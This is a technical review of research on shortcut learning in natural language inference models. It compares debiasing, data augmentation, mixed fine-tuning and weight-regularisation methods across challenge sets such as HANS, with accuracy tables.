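- **Misleading matches between the sentences.** HANS has 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The misleading-words set has 650 pairs for which a simple classifier based on individual words strongly favours a wrong label.
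- **Word meaning and logic.** The lexical set has 9,900 pairs that turn on relations such as synonymy and antonymy. The swapped set reverses premise and hypothesis in 9,800 MultiNLI pairs. A contradiction remains one after the swap, and other pairs should not become one.
- **Stress tests.** These are the word-overlap, negation, length-mismatch and spelling sets of Naik and colleagues.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS. In one type of HANS pair, the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but a model that relies on shared words will predict "entailment". Other pairs target narrower versions of this shortcut. In some, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In others, it is a complete clause from the premise,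 as with "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Training on MultiNLI encourages models to rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Half the pairs in HANS are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. BERT labeled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly but few of the others.

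Adding 30,000 examples built from the same templates largely fixed this, and BERT's clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT still did well on withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but it got 0% on withheld passive sentences that entailed their hypotheses. The added data still contained many passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT may have learned to associate the passive with non-entailment.

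### Two ways to discount a shortcut

Liu, Zheng and colleagues took both their debiasing methods from *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019). Each method starts with a bias-only model, a classifier given only the features behind the shortcut. For word overlap, these features include the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The main model then trains on the full text, with the bias-only model's predictions held fixed.

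Reweighting gives example *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = 1 − *b*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The training loss is the weighted average Σ*w*ᵢℓᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on the example. Examples that the shortcut solves therefore count for little.

The product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

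*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*)

Here *p* and *b* are the probabilities from the main and bias-only models. The loss depends on *p̂*, but training updates only the main model, which is used alone at test time.

Suppose the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the main model is undecided and gives each label a third. The losses on this example are:

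| Correct label | Ordinary loss | Reweighted loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Contradiction | 1.10 | 0.99 | 2.30 |

Both methods leave the main model little to learn when the shortcut is right. The product gives it a stronger training signal when the shortcut is wrong, because the main model must favour contradiction over entailment by more than 8 to 1 for the combined prediction to be correct.

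Probability theory justifies the product if the shortcut features and the rest of the text are independent given the label, and the labels are equally common. The probability of a label given the whole text is then proportional to the product of its probabilities given each part. The bias-only model supplies the probability given the shortcut features, which leaves the main model to learn the probability given the rest of the text.

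Clark and colleagues showed where each method fails by adding artificial clues to MultiNLI. One clue ruled out a wrong label without identifying the right one. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so reweighting gave the examples nearly equal weights. On data with a random clue, reweighting raised accuracy from 68.1% to only 70.4%, while the product raised it to 77.3%. With another clue that violated the independence assumption, the product overcorrected, and the main model became biased against whichever label the clue suggested.

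### Debiasing against one shortcut at a time

Liu, Zheng and colleagues debiased BERT-base against word overlap, sentence length and hypotheses that give away the label. Their hypothesis-only model classified 60.4% of MultiNLI's development pairs correctly. Their length model classified 41.3% correctly, about 6 points better than always choosing the most common label. The table shows median accuracy over three runs, in per cent. "R" stands for reweighting and "P" for the product. "Other NLI data" is the average score on four general-purpose datasets.

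| Test set | No debiasing | Overlap, R | Overlap, P | Hypothesis, R | Hypothesis, P | Length, R | Length, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
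| Lexical | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swapped | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Other NLI data | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| MultiNLI (clean) | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

The product method aimed at word overlap raised HANS accuracy by 7.2 points but lowered accuracy on surface patterns by 3.8. Both overlap methods also lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard, misleading words and swapped pairs. The lexical set was the exception, with accuracy rising by 1.4 and 2.2 points. Many of its pairs differ by a single word, so a model that relies on overlap will tend to miss the contradictions.

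Liu, Zheng and colleagues conclude that each kind of debiasing helps on the challenge set it was designed for. Their evidence is strong only for word overlap. Hypothesis debiasing changed accuracy on SNLI-hard and surface patterns by less than a point in either direction, and length debiasing raised accuracy on length mismatch by half a point or less, where BERT had little accuracy to recover.

Length debiasing by reweighting lowered HANS accuracy by 6.9 points and clean accuracy by 3.2 points. This harm is hard to explain, because a well-calibrated length model that is right 41% of the time would seldom be confident. It should therefore give most examples similar weights and change the training only slightly. The length model may have been overconfident.

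Some of the smaller effects could be noise. On the surface-pattern set, 3.8 points is only 14 pairs. HANS is large, but its scores vary between training runs. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 53.5% on HANS over five training runs of BERT-base on MultiNLI, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That average is 10 points below the baseline here, although the model and data are nominally the same. Training length also matters, since *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten epochs, instead of the usual three, significantly improves HANS accuracy. Comparing HANS scores from different papers is therefore not a reliable way to tell which method is better. For instance, Clark and colleagues found that reweighting scored slightly higher than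 the product on HANS, at 69.2% against 67.9%, while Liu, Zheng and colleagues found the reverse.

### Correlated scores and conflicting training effects

Predicting these side effects without training a new model for each one would be useful. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained ten kinds of model on MultiNLI, from pre-BERT networks to RoBERTa-large, three times each. They then calculated the correlation between accuracies on each pair of challenge sets across the 30 runs. Accuracy on HANS correlated most strongly with accuracy on the misleading-words and swapped sets, and only weakly with accuracy on the lexical set.

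Such correlations reflect differences between models, and stronger models tend to do better on everything. RoBERTa-large scored 80.0% on HANS and 79.2% on surface patterns, compared with 50.2% and 54.4% for the decomposable attention model. So the two sets would correlate even if they tested unrelated skills.

The published medians allow a comparison between this and the effect of training. Across the ten models, HANS and surface-pattern accuracy have a correlation of 0.90. The gap between older and newer models accounts for part of this, since the correlation is 0.76 among the six pre-trained models. Across the six debiased versions of BERT-base, the correlation is −0.82, because the methods that helped most on HANS did the most harm on surface patterns. Six points are too few for a precise estimate, but the change of sign shows that using one kind of correlation to predict the other is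 risky.

The lexical set, by contrast, was among the sets least correlated with HANS, but debiasing against word overlap improved accuracy on both.

### Combining several defences

Because each method had its own side effects, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to defend against all three shortcuts at once. The first multiplies the weights from the three bias-only models. The second adds all three bias-only models to the product of experts. The third uses reweighting to train one model per shortcut, then combines the models' predictions.

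| Test set | No debiasing | Multiplied weights | Added experts | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Lexical | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Swapped | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
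| Other NLI data | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| MultiNLI (clean) | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Multiplying the weights from the three reweighting methods gave lower accuracy on HANS than any single defence. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points, whereas it would have risen by 0.4 points if the three methods' effects had added up.

One likely reason is that multiplication gives little weight to examples that only one shortcut can solve. Suppose a pair contradicts the word-overlap shortcut, so the overlap model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1. Based on that model alone, the pair would get a weight of 0.9. But if the hypothesis-only model is 90% sure of the correct label, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. MultiNLI has very few pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, so losing them harms the model.

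Adding experts to the product can count the same evidence twice, because the length model and the hypothesis-only model can both use the length of the hypothesis.

Each model in the ensemble trains with its own weights on the training pairs, so one model can still learn from a pair that another nearly ignores. The ensemble scored 72.5% on HANS, higher than any of its members (69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9%). This can happen when the members are confident about different pairs. The ensemble did worse than ordinary BERT on only one challenge set in the table, misleading words, by half a point, or about three pairs.

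The comparison lacks a control ensemble of three ordinary BERT models, which matters because combining models alone often improves accuracy. A later experiment in the same paper partly addresses this gap. An ensemble of three RoBERTa-large models with identical training data scored 77.5% on HANS, below the 79.6% of a single model, so ensembling does not always improve HANS accuracy. Because three full models must process every input, the ensemble needs roughly three times the computation and memory of an ordinary model, while a single debiased model needs no more than an ordinary one.

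Combining defences within one model can also work. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) debiased BERT against word overlap and hypotheses that give away the label. Debiasing against hypotheses alone raised accuracy on hard MultiNLI pairs by 1.7 points but lowered HANS accuracy by 1.5. A product of experts using both bias-only models raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the hard pairs and 6.2 on HANS, and clean accuracy barely changed. A second method computed a single weight from the average of the two bias-only models' probabilities, which avoids the problem with multiplying them. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the hard pairs and 7.2 on HANS.

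Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not use a length expert, which may explain much of the difference. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that length debiasing alone lowered HANS accuracy by 4.3 to 6.9 points. Another option is to adjust for how strong each shortcut is in the training data. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) did this for question answering and gained about two points on average across six unfamiliar datasets.

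### Swapped, substituted and paraphrased training data

Debiasing requires developers to know the shortcut in advance. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also tried four general ways of generating new examples, each of which doubled the size of MultiNLI:

- **Swap:** exchange the premise and hypothesis. Contradictions keep their label, and an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models labels the rest.
- **Synonyms:** replace nouns, verbs and adjectives in the hypothesis with dictionary synonyms that fit the neighbouring words.
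- **Masked words:** hide 30% of the hypothesis's content words and replace each with one of BERT-large's top 100 guesses.
- **Paraphrase:** translate the hypothesis into German and back.

The last row below shows how often the labels of 50 sampled examples agreed with the majority vote of three annotators.

| Test set | No augmentation | Swap | Synonyms | Masked words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
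| SNLI-hard | 72.2 | 71.7 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| Lexical | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |
| Swapped | 82.6 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Stress tests (average) | 63.5 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 |
| Other NLI data | 58.0 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
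| MultiNLI (clean) | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| Labels judged correct | – | 84.0 | 82.0 | 88.1 | 92.9 |

Swapping the premise and hypothesis gave the largest gain on the swapped set, as expected, and also helped on the stress tests and misleading words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues had suggested swapping as a remedy for hypotheses whose wording gives away the label, because it puts that wording in the premise as well. But accuracy fell slightly on both sets that test for such hypotheses. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from the labels that the stronger RoBERTa models supplied rather than from the swapping.

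Synonyms did the most harm, with losses of 1.4 to 2.4 points on HANS, surface patterns and SNLI-hard. They also had the least accurate labels. Paraphrases had the most accurate labels and caused no loss larger than 0.1 points on a challenge set. Their 2.7-point gain on HANS is the largest, but training runs could easily differ by that much.

### Merging training sets

Merging existing datasets had fewer side effects. Liu, Zheng and colleagues combined MultiNLI, SNLI, ANLI and DNLI, a collection converted from other language tasks, into a training set of 1.35 million examples. Training RoBERTa-base on this set instead of MultiNLI alone raised its accuracy on HANS from 72.0% to 77.0%, on the lexical set from 89.6% to 94.7% and on the stress tests from 66.4% to 69.1%. Accuracy didn't fall on any of the challenge sets, and clean accuracy rose from 87.4% to 87.7%.

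The 6-point gain on SNLI-hard is less impressive because those pairs come from SNLI's own test set. RoBERTa-base trained on ANLI alone scored only 57.9% on HANS and 60.6% on surface patterns. Training on ANLI and the other three datasets together gave 77.0% and 81.7%, about 2 points higher on each than training on those three without ANLI. Data written to fool models seems to help more when added to other training data than when used in place of it.

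None of these methods helped as much as using a better model. With MultiNLI as the only NLI training data, switching from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large raised HANS accuracy by 16.2 points and the average over all the challenge sets from 72.4% to 81.5%.

### Later studies with several challenge sets

Wu and colleagues used the same challenge sets to test a method that targets many shortcuts at once. They had GPT-2 generate new NLI pairs, then filtered out those containing features that were too closely tied to a label. The features included single words, word pairs, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. For a feature that occurs in *n* examples, a share *p* of which have a given label, they calculated

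*z* = (*p* − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3) / *n*)

For example, if half of 900 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions, *z* would be 10.6, so the link would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The filter recalculates these values as it processes the data in batches, because removing one shortcut can strengthen another.

Filtering both MultiNLI and the generated pairs raised BERT-base's average over the challenge sets from 71.2% to 75.4%. HANS accuracy rose by 13.4 points and surface-pattern accuracy by 4.1, so the conflict between them did not appear here. No group of challenge sets lost accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the development set. Adding filtered pairs to unfiltered MultiNLI raised the average less, to 74.3%, but it also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points.

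These training sets were almost twice as large as MultiNLI, and RoBERTa-large helped select the generated pairs, so removing shortcuts may not account for the whole gain. The benefit also shrank with stronger models, to 0.9 points on average for RoBERTa-large. *IBADR* (2023), which also refines the training data, reports improvements on nearly all the same test sets.

More recent work also uses these tests. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) trains a model with a form of reweighting. This lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the model still did poorly on negation and numbers. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) evaluates prompted rather than fine-tuned models on HANS, surface patterns, negation, the stress tests and ANLI.

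Other studies pair MultiNLI with HANS, including *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), which fine-tunes Llama-2-7B, and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026). The second paper reports HANS accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs, which shows whether a model has merely changed its preferred answer. But results on MultiNLI and HANS alone could not have revealed the loss on surface patterns that came with BERT's gain on HANS.

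## Fine-tuning one model on several perturbation sets

A specialist model only helps if its user knows which perturbation to expect, and keeping one model per perturbation becomes impractical as the list grows. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried to train a single model for all five of their INFOTABS perturbations. They started from the same RoBERTa-large baseline each time and compared three procedures:

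- Sequential training: fine-tune on 500 examples of one perturbation, then on 500 of the next, until the model has gone through all five sets.
- Mixed training: draw the same number of examples from each set, pool them and fine-tune on the pool.
- Dynamic mixed training: fine-tune on a pool that contains more examples from the sets where the baseline did worse.

They scored each model by its mean gain over the baseline on the five perturbed test sets. For mixed training with 500 examples per set, the calculation is:

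| Test set | Baseline | Mixed training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 57.30 | 56.98 | −0.32 |
| Negation | 46.90 | 66.06 | +19.16 |
| Number | 67.20 | 82.02 | +14.82 |
| Location | 70.20 | 80.52 | +10.32 |
| Paraphrase | 67.10 | 65.64 | −1.46 |

The changes add up to 42.52 points, so the score is 42.52 / 5 = +8.5.

This score does not include clean accuracy. It also counts numbers and locations separately, although training on either one improves both by similar amounts, so it favours methods that do well on that pair.

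### Sequential training

A model can be fine-tuned on five sets, one after another, in 120 orders. Gupta and colleagues tested four of these orders, which they derived from two averages of the values in the transfer table. A perturbation's column average is the mean change in accuracy on that perturbation after training on each of the other four. For the numbers perturbation, this is (−2.9 + 2.4 + 17.4 + 3.1) / 4 = +5.0. A perturbation's row average is the mean change in accuracy on the other four after training on that perturbation. For numbers, this is (−10.0 + 2.7 + 12.8 − 9.5) / 4 = −1.0.

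| Perturbation | Column average | Row average |
|---|---|---|
| Character | −5.9 | −2.3 |
| Negation | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| Number | +5.0 | −1.0 |
| Location | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Paraphrase | −6.7 | −1.1 |

Sorting by each average, in ascending and descending order, gives the four sequences. The paper's sequences differ slightly from the ones these figures produce. Paraphrase should come before character by ascending column average, but the paper reverses them. The order by ascending row average should be character, negation, paraphrase, number, location, but the paper puts paraphrase first. The last two places are the same either way, and the end of the sequence mattered most.

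Accuracy in per cent, with the orders as the paper lists them:

| Order of training | Alpha-1 | Character | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.72 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | – |
| Character, paraphrase, negation, location, number | 61.67 | 48.8 | 54.6 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.6 | +4.42 |
| Number, location, negation, paraphrase, character | 74.67 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 65.3 | 68.0 | −0.62 |
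| Paraphrase, character, negation, number, location | 55.00 | 46.8 | 50.9 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 51.3 | +2.14 |
| Location, number, negation, character, paraphrase | 73.44 | 56.5 | 45.1 | 60.0 | 71.6 | 65.8 | −1.94 |

Accuracy on changed numbers was 85.4% when number training came last and 56.1% when it came first. The second figure is 11.1 points below the baseline, which was not trained on changed numbers.

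This is catastrophic forgetting. At each stage, the training loss depends only on the current examples, so the updates can undo what the model learned earlier. In all four orders, final accuracy on alpha-1 was within 0.8 points of that of the specialist trained only on the last set. For example, the model trained on locations last scored 55.00%, and the location specialist scored 55.78%. The 2,000 examples from the other four sets made almost no difference to clean accuracy.

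Forgetting can't fully explain the result, though. If the sequentially trained model had forgotten everything except its final character training, it should have scored about as well on changed numbers as the character specialist, but it scored 56.1% compared with the specialist's 64.3%. The later stages may have overcorrected. If number and location training had made the model answer "contradiction" more often, the sets that followed could have made it give that answer too rarely. The model also retained some earlier training, scoring 57.3% on negations compared with 43.7% for the character specialist.

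Gupta and colleagues use the column averages to argue that the best sequential order scores highest because it leaves the perturbations that are easier to learn until the end. But both ascending orders end with numbers and locations, and both descending orders begin with them. Any order that ends with this pair produces large gains in two of the five columns. Averaging numbers and locations and counting them as one perturbation lowers the best sequential score from +4.4 to +1.4, but lowers the mixed-training score only from +8.5 to +7.5.

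### Mixed training

Shuffling the same 2,500 examples together raised the score by 4.1 points over the best sequential order. The shuffled results are averages over five random seeds, while the sequential results appear to come from single runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise.

| Examples per set | Alpha-1 | Alpha-2 | Alpha-3 | Character | Negation | Number | Location | Paraphrase | Score |
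|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 | – |
| 100 | 70.4 | 65.2 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 66.0 | +5.82 |
| 200 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 64.7 | +6.73 |
| 300 | 71.9 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 65.1 | +7.02 |
| 400 | 72.1 | 64.5 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 64.6 | +7.64 |
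| 500 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 | +8.50 |

The best specialist by the same measure is the one trained on negation, which scored +3.5 with 500 examples. Mixed training with 100 examples per set also used 500 in total and scored +5.8, so its advantage doesn't depend on having more data.

Five specialist models, each tested only on its own perturbation, gained an average of 12.1 points. Mixed training achieved 70% of that gain with one model and did not require identifying the perturbation in each input. The mixed model scored 1.2 to 5.8 points lower than the matching specialist on every set.

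All the gains were on the three label-changing perturbations. Accuracy on character errors and paraphrases was slightly below the baseline at every sample size, but mixing prevented the losses of about 10 points that number and location training had caused on these two sets. More than half of the improvement between 100 and 500 examples per set came from negation.

Clean accuracy barely changed on alpha-1, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%, and fell slightly on alpha-2. The character and paraphrase sets probably prevented much of the loss, because fine-tuning on a mix of only the three label-changing sets reduced accuracy on alpha-1 to 58.0%. Misspelt and reworded hypotheses keep their original labels, so they work much like ordinary examples.

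The score on alpha-3, whose tables cover unfamiliar subjects, fell from 62.3% to 59.2%. The drop was about the same at every sample size, whereas the alpha-1 score recovered as the training set grew. This difference could come from extra training on familiar kinds of table, or from overlap between the challenge examples and alpha-1, which the paper's description of its data doesn't rule out. The drop on alpha-3 is about two standard errors, and the results at the five sample sizes aren't independent evidence for it because they are all compared with the same baseline run.

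Mixing perturbation types also did well outside NLI. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), models fine-tuned on a mix of character, word and sentence perturbations had the most stable average robustness. For some models, including CodeLlama-7B, training on character perturbations alone worked as well as the mix, or slightly better.

### Dynamic mixed training

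Gupta and colleagues say that each set's share of the dynamic mix depends on the inverse of the baseline's accuracy on that set, but the shares they report are proportional to the baseline's error rates. For negation, the error rate is 100 − 46.9 = 53.1%, and the five error rates add up to 191.3, which gives a share of 53.1 / 191.3 = 0.278.

| Set | Baseline accuracy | Share by inverse accuracy | Share by error rate | Printed share |
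|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 57.3 | 0.211 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Negation | 46.9 | 0.258 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Number | 67.2 | 0.180 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Location | 70.2 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase | 67.1 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

The practical difference is small. In a pool of 1,500, error rates give 417 negation examples and inverse accuracies give 386.

A fair comparison with mixed training uses the same total number of examples:

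| Total examples | Mixed score | Dynamic score | Difference on negation | Mean difference on the other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +5.82 | +5.25 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| 1,000 | +6.73 | +7.22 | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| 1,500 | +7.02 | +7.85 | +4.1 | 0.0 |

Dynamic mixing did worse than ordinary mixed training at 500 examples and slightly better at the two larger sizes, where its whole advantage came from negation. It scored 65.4% on negations with 417 negation examples, while ordinary mixed training scored 63.7% with 400 and 66.1% with 500, so the extra negation examples can explain most of the improvement. The highest overall score was +8.5, from ordinary mixed training with 2,500 examples, but dynamic mixing wasn't tested at that size. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

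A low baseline score does not show how much accuracy training can recover. Character errors received the second-largest share of the pool, yet accuracy on them never rose above the baseline. The gain from each additional batch of examples would be a better guide to dividing the pool, and on that basis negation should get more of it and character errors less. However, the misspelt examples may be helping to protect accuracy on clean inputs.

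### Adding ordinary examples

None of these mixes contained unperturbed hypotheses. In the most direct NLI test of adding them, Román Jaimes mixed ordinary SNLI pairs with the contrast examples, which prevented most of the loss of clean accuracy.

He also varied the amount of data. As the number of contrast examples grew towards 29,000, SNLI accuracy fell steadily in the runs without ordinary pairs but stayed near 88.4% in the runs with them. Consistency rose along almost the same curve in both cases and levelled off at about 81%. The mixed runs had twice as many examples per epoch, so less training doesn't explain why their accuracy held steady. However, Román Jaimes describes using a fiftieth of the original learning rate as part of his method. If the runs without ordinary pairs used a higher rate, that would account for some of the difference.

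Including ordinary training data can protect clean accuracy but reduce robustness. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) trained a small model to reproduce a larger one's predictions, with 4,695 added examples aimed at the word-overlap shortcut. Using only the added examples in this step gave 81.6% on MultiNLI and 68.3% on the HANS challenge set. Using the ordinary data as well raised MultiNLI accuracy to 84.3% but lowered HANS accuracy to 65.1%.

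*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested several ratios of original to adversarial examples, but its results are hard to use. A language model wrote hypotheses that an SNLI-trained RoBERTa-base got wrong, and RoBERTa-base was then trained on them. The paper's formula gives the best ratio as one original example to four adversarial ones, but its discussion of the results gives the reverse. The original examples also had no forgetting to prevent, since training on adversarial examples alone raised SNLI accuracy from 88.5% to 90.5%. The reported ANLI baseline of 75.0% is also surprisingly high, since the larger RoBERTa trained on SNLI scored only 28% to 43% on ANLI's three parts in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*.

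Ordinary examples can also help a model retain one task while it is fine-tuned on another. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025), a model fine-tuned only on mathematics scored 16.5% on NLI. Mixing in NLI examples raised this to 86.2% with no loss in mathematics, and the smallest share of NLI data was enough to reach about 84%. Since 16.5% is well below chance, the mathematics-only model had probably stopped giving usable labels, which is a different failure from losing accuracy on one perturbation.

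### Restricting changes to the weights

Developers can also protect clean accuracy without using the original data in every update. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, added a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to the original task:

*L*(θ) = *L*_challenge(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value before inoculation, θᵢ is its current value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to that weight. It is the average of the squared gradients over a sample of original examples.

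Suppose λ is 10 million, the value Thorne and Vlachos selected, and a weight moves by 0.01. If *F*ᵢ is 0.000001, the penalty is 0.0005. If *F*ᵢ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.5, nearly half the loss of 1.1 for a model guessing among three labels. Training therefore mainly changes the weights that the original task hardly uses. Setting every *F*ᵢ to 1 gives L2 regularisation, which penalises changes to all weights equally.

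They tested the penalty on the two stress tests for which inoculation had reduced clean accuracy most. On numerical reasoning, ordinary inoculation lowered ESIM's MultiNLI accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4%. With the penalty, accuracy fell only to 76.8%, but the model needed more challenge examples to learn the task.

The antonym set contains only contradictions. Without the penalty, ESIM learned to predict contradiction for every input, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell almost to chance. A suitable penalty reduced this drop while keeping challenge accuracy nearly perfect. This is the clearest evidence that the labels in a challenge set can cause what looks like catastrophic forgetting. It also suggests balancing the labels before changing the training method.

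Their more detailed results are for fact verification, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either. They used about 700 counterfactual examples, all labelled "supports" or "refutes". The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Training | BERT, original test | BERT, counterfactual test | RoBERTa, original test | RoBERTa, counterfactual test |
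|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Both datasets merged from the start | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Inoculation | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Inoculation with L2 | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Inoculation with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

Elastic weight consolidation reduced BERT's 8.1-point loss on the original test by 3.4 points, but it also lowered the score on the counterfactual test by 2.0 points. When Thorne and Vlachos varied the training settings, elastic weight consolidation lost less accuracy on the original test than ordinary inoculation did for the same gain on the counterfactual test.

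Merging the datasets from the start did not reduce these two models' accuracy on the original data. McCoy and colleagues had found the same for BERT, though not for all their models, when they added HANS-like examples to MultiNLI. Merging gave BERT 36% of the gain from inoculation and RoBERTa 69%. A stronger model seems to need fewer examples to learn from a small minority of its training data, so merging may be the better choice for newer models when the developer can repeat the full training, although the table doesn't establish this for NLI.

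Elastic weight consolidation would also suit sequential training, where it could protect what the model learned from each perturbation set as it trains on later ones. Gupta and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Choosing when to stop and which examples to use

A simpler safeguard is to consider clean accuracy when choosing the final model. Liu and colleagues stopped training based on accuracy on the original development set. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) used "lossless inoculation", which searches over training settings and keeps the model with the highest average accuracy on the original and challenge data.

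The measure's name overstates what it shows. The INFOTABS negation specialist averages (66.94 + 71.9) / 2 = 69.4%, compared with 59.8% for its baseline, even though it loses almost 6 points on alpha-1. Weighting the two scores equally is appropriate only if about half of the model's inputs contain the perturbation.

Another approach is to choose the challenge examples more carefully. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this on question answering. The challenge set adds misleading sentences to passages from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. They trained ELECTRA-Small on this set for five epochs and recorded how well the model answered each question after every epoch. They then used the questions whose scores varied most as the inoculation set for a fresh copy of the model. The table gives F1 scores, which measure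 the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Inoculation | Examples | SQuAD | Challenge set | Challenge set, sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| Random examples | 700 | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| Most variable examples | 500 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

In the table, Chen and Tanrikulu's method, cartographic selection, gave higher scores on both challenge sets with fewer examples, but slightly lower scores on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, an unrelated dataset. This contradicts their claim that the method does less damage to performance elsewhere. They also describe the gains as applying to the full challenge set, which would include the examples used for inoculation.

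The nearest NLI experiment used ordinary examples rather than perturbed ones. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs, replaced up to 500 pairs per label with ones on which the fine-tuned model was most uncertain, and trained again with the same label proportions. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 92.8% on SNLI and from 59.6% to 61.1% on average across six difficult datasets.

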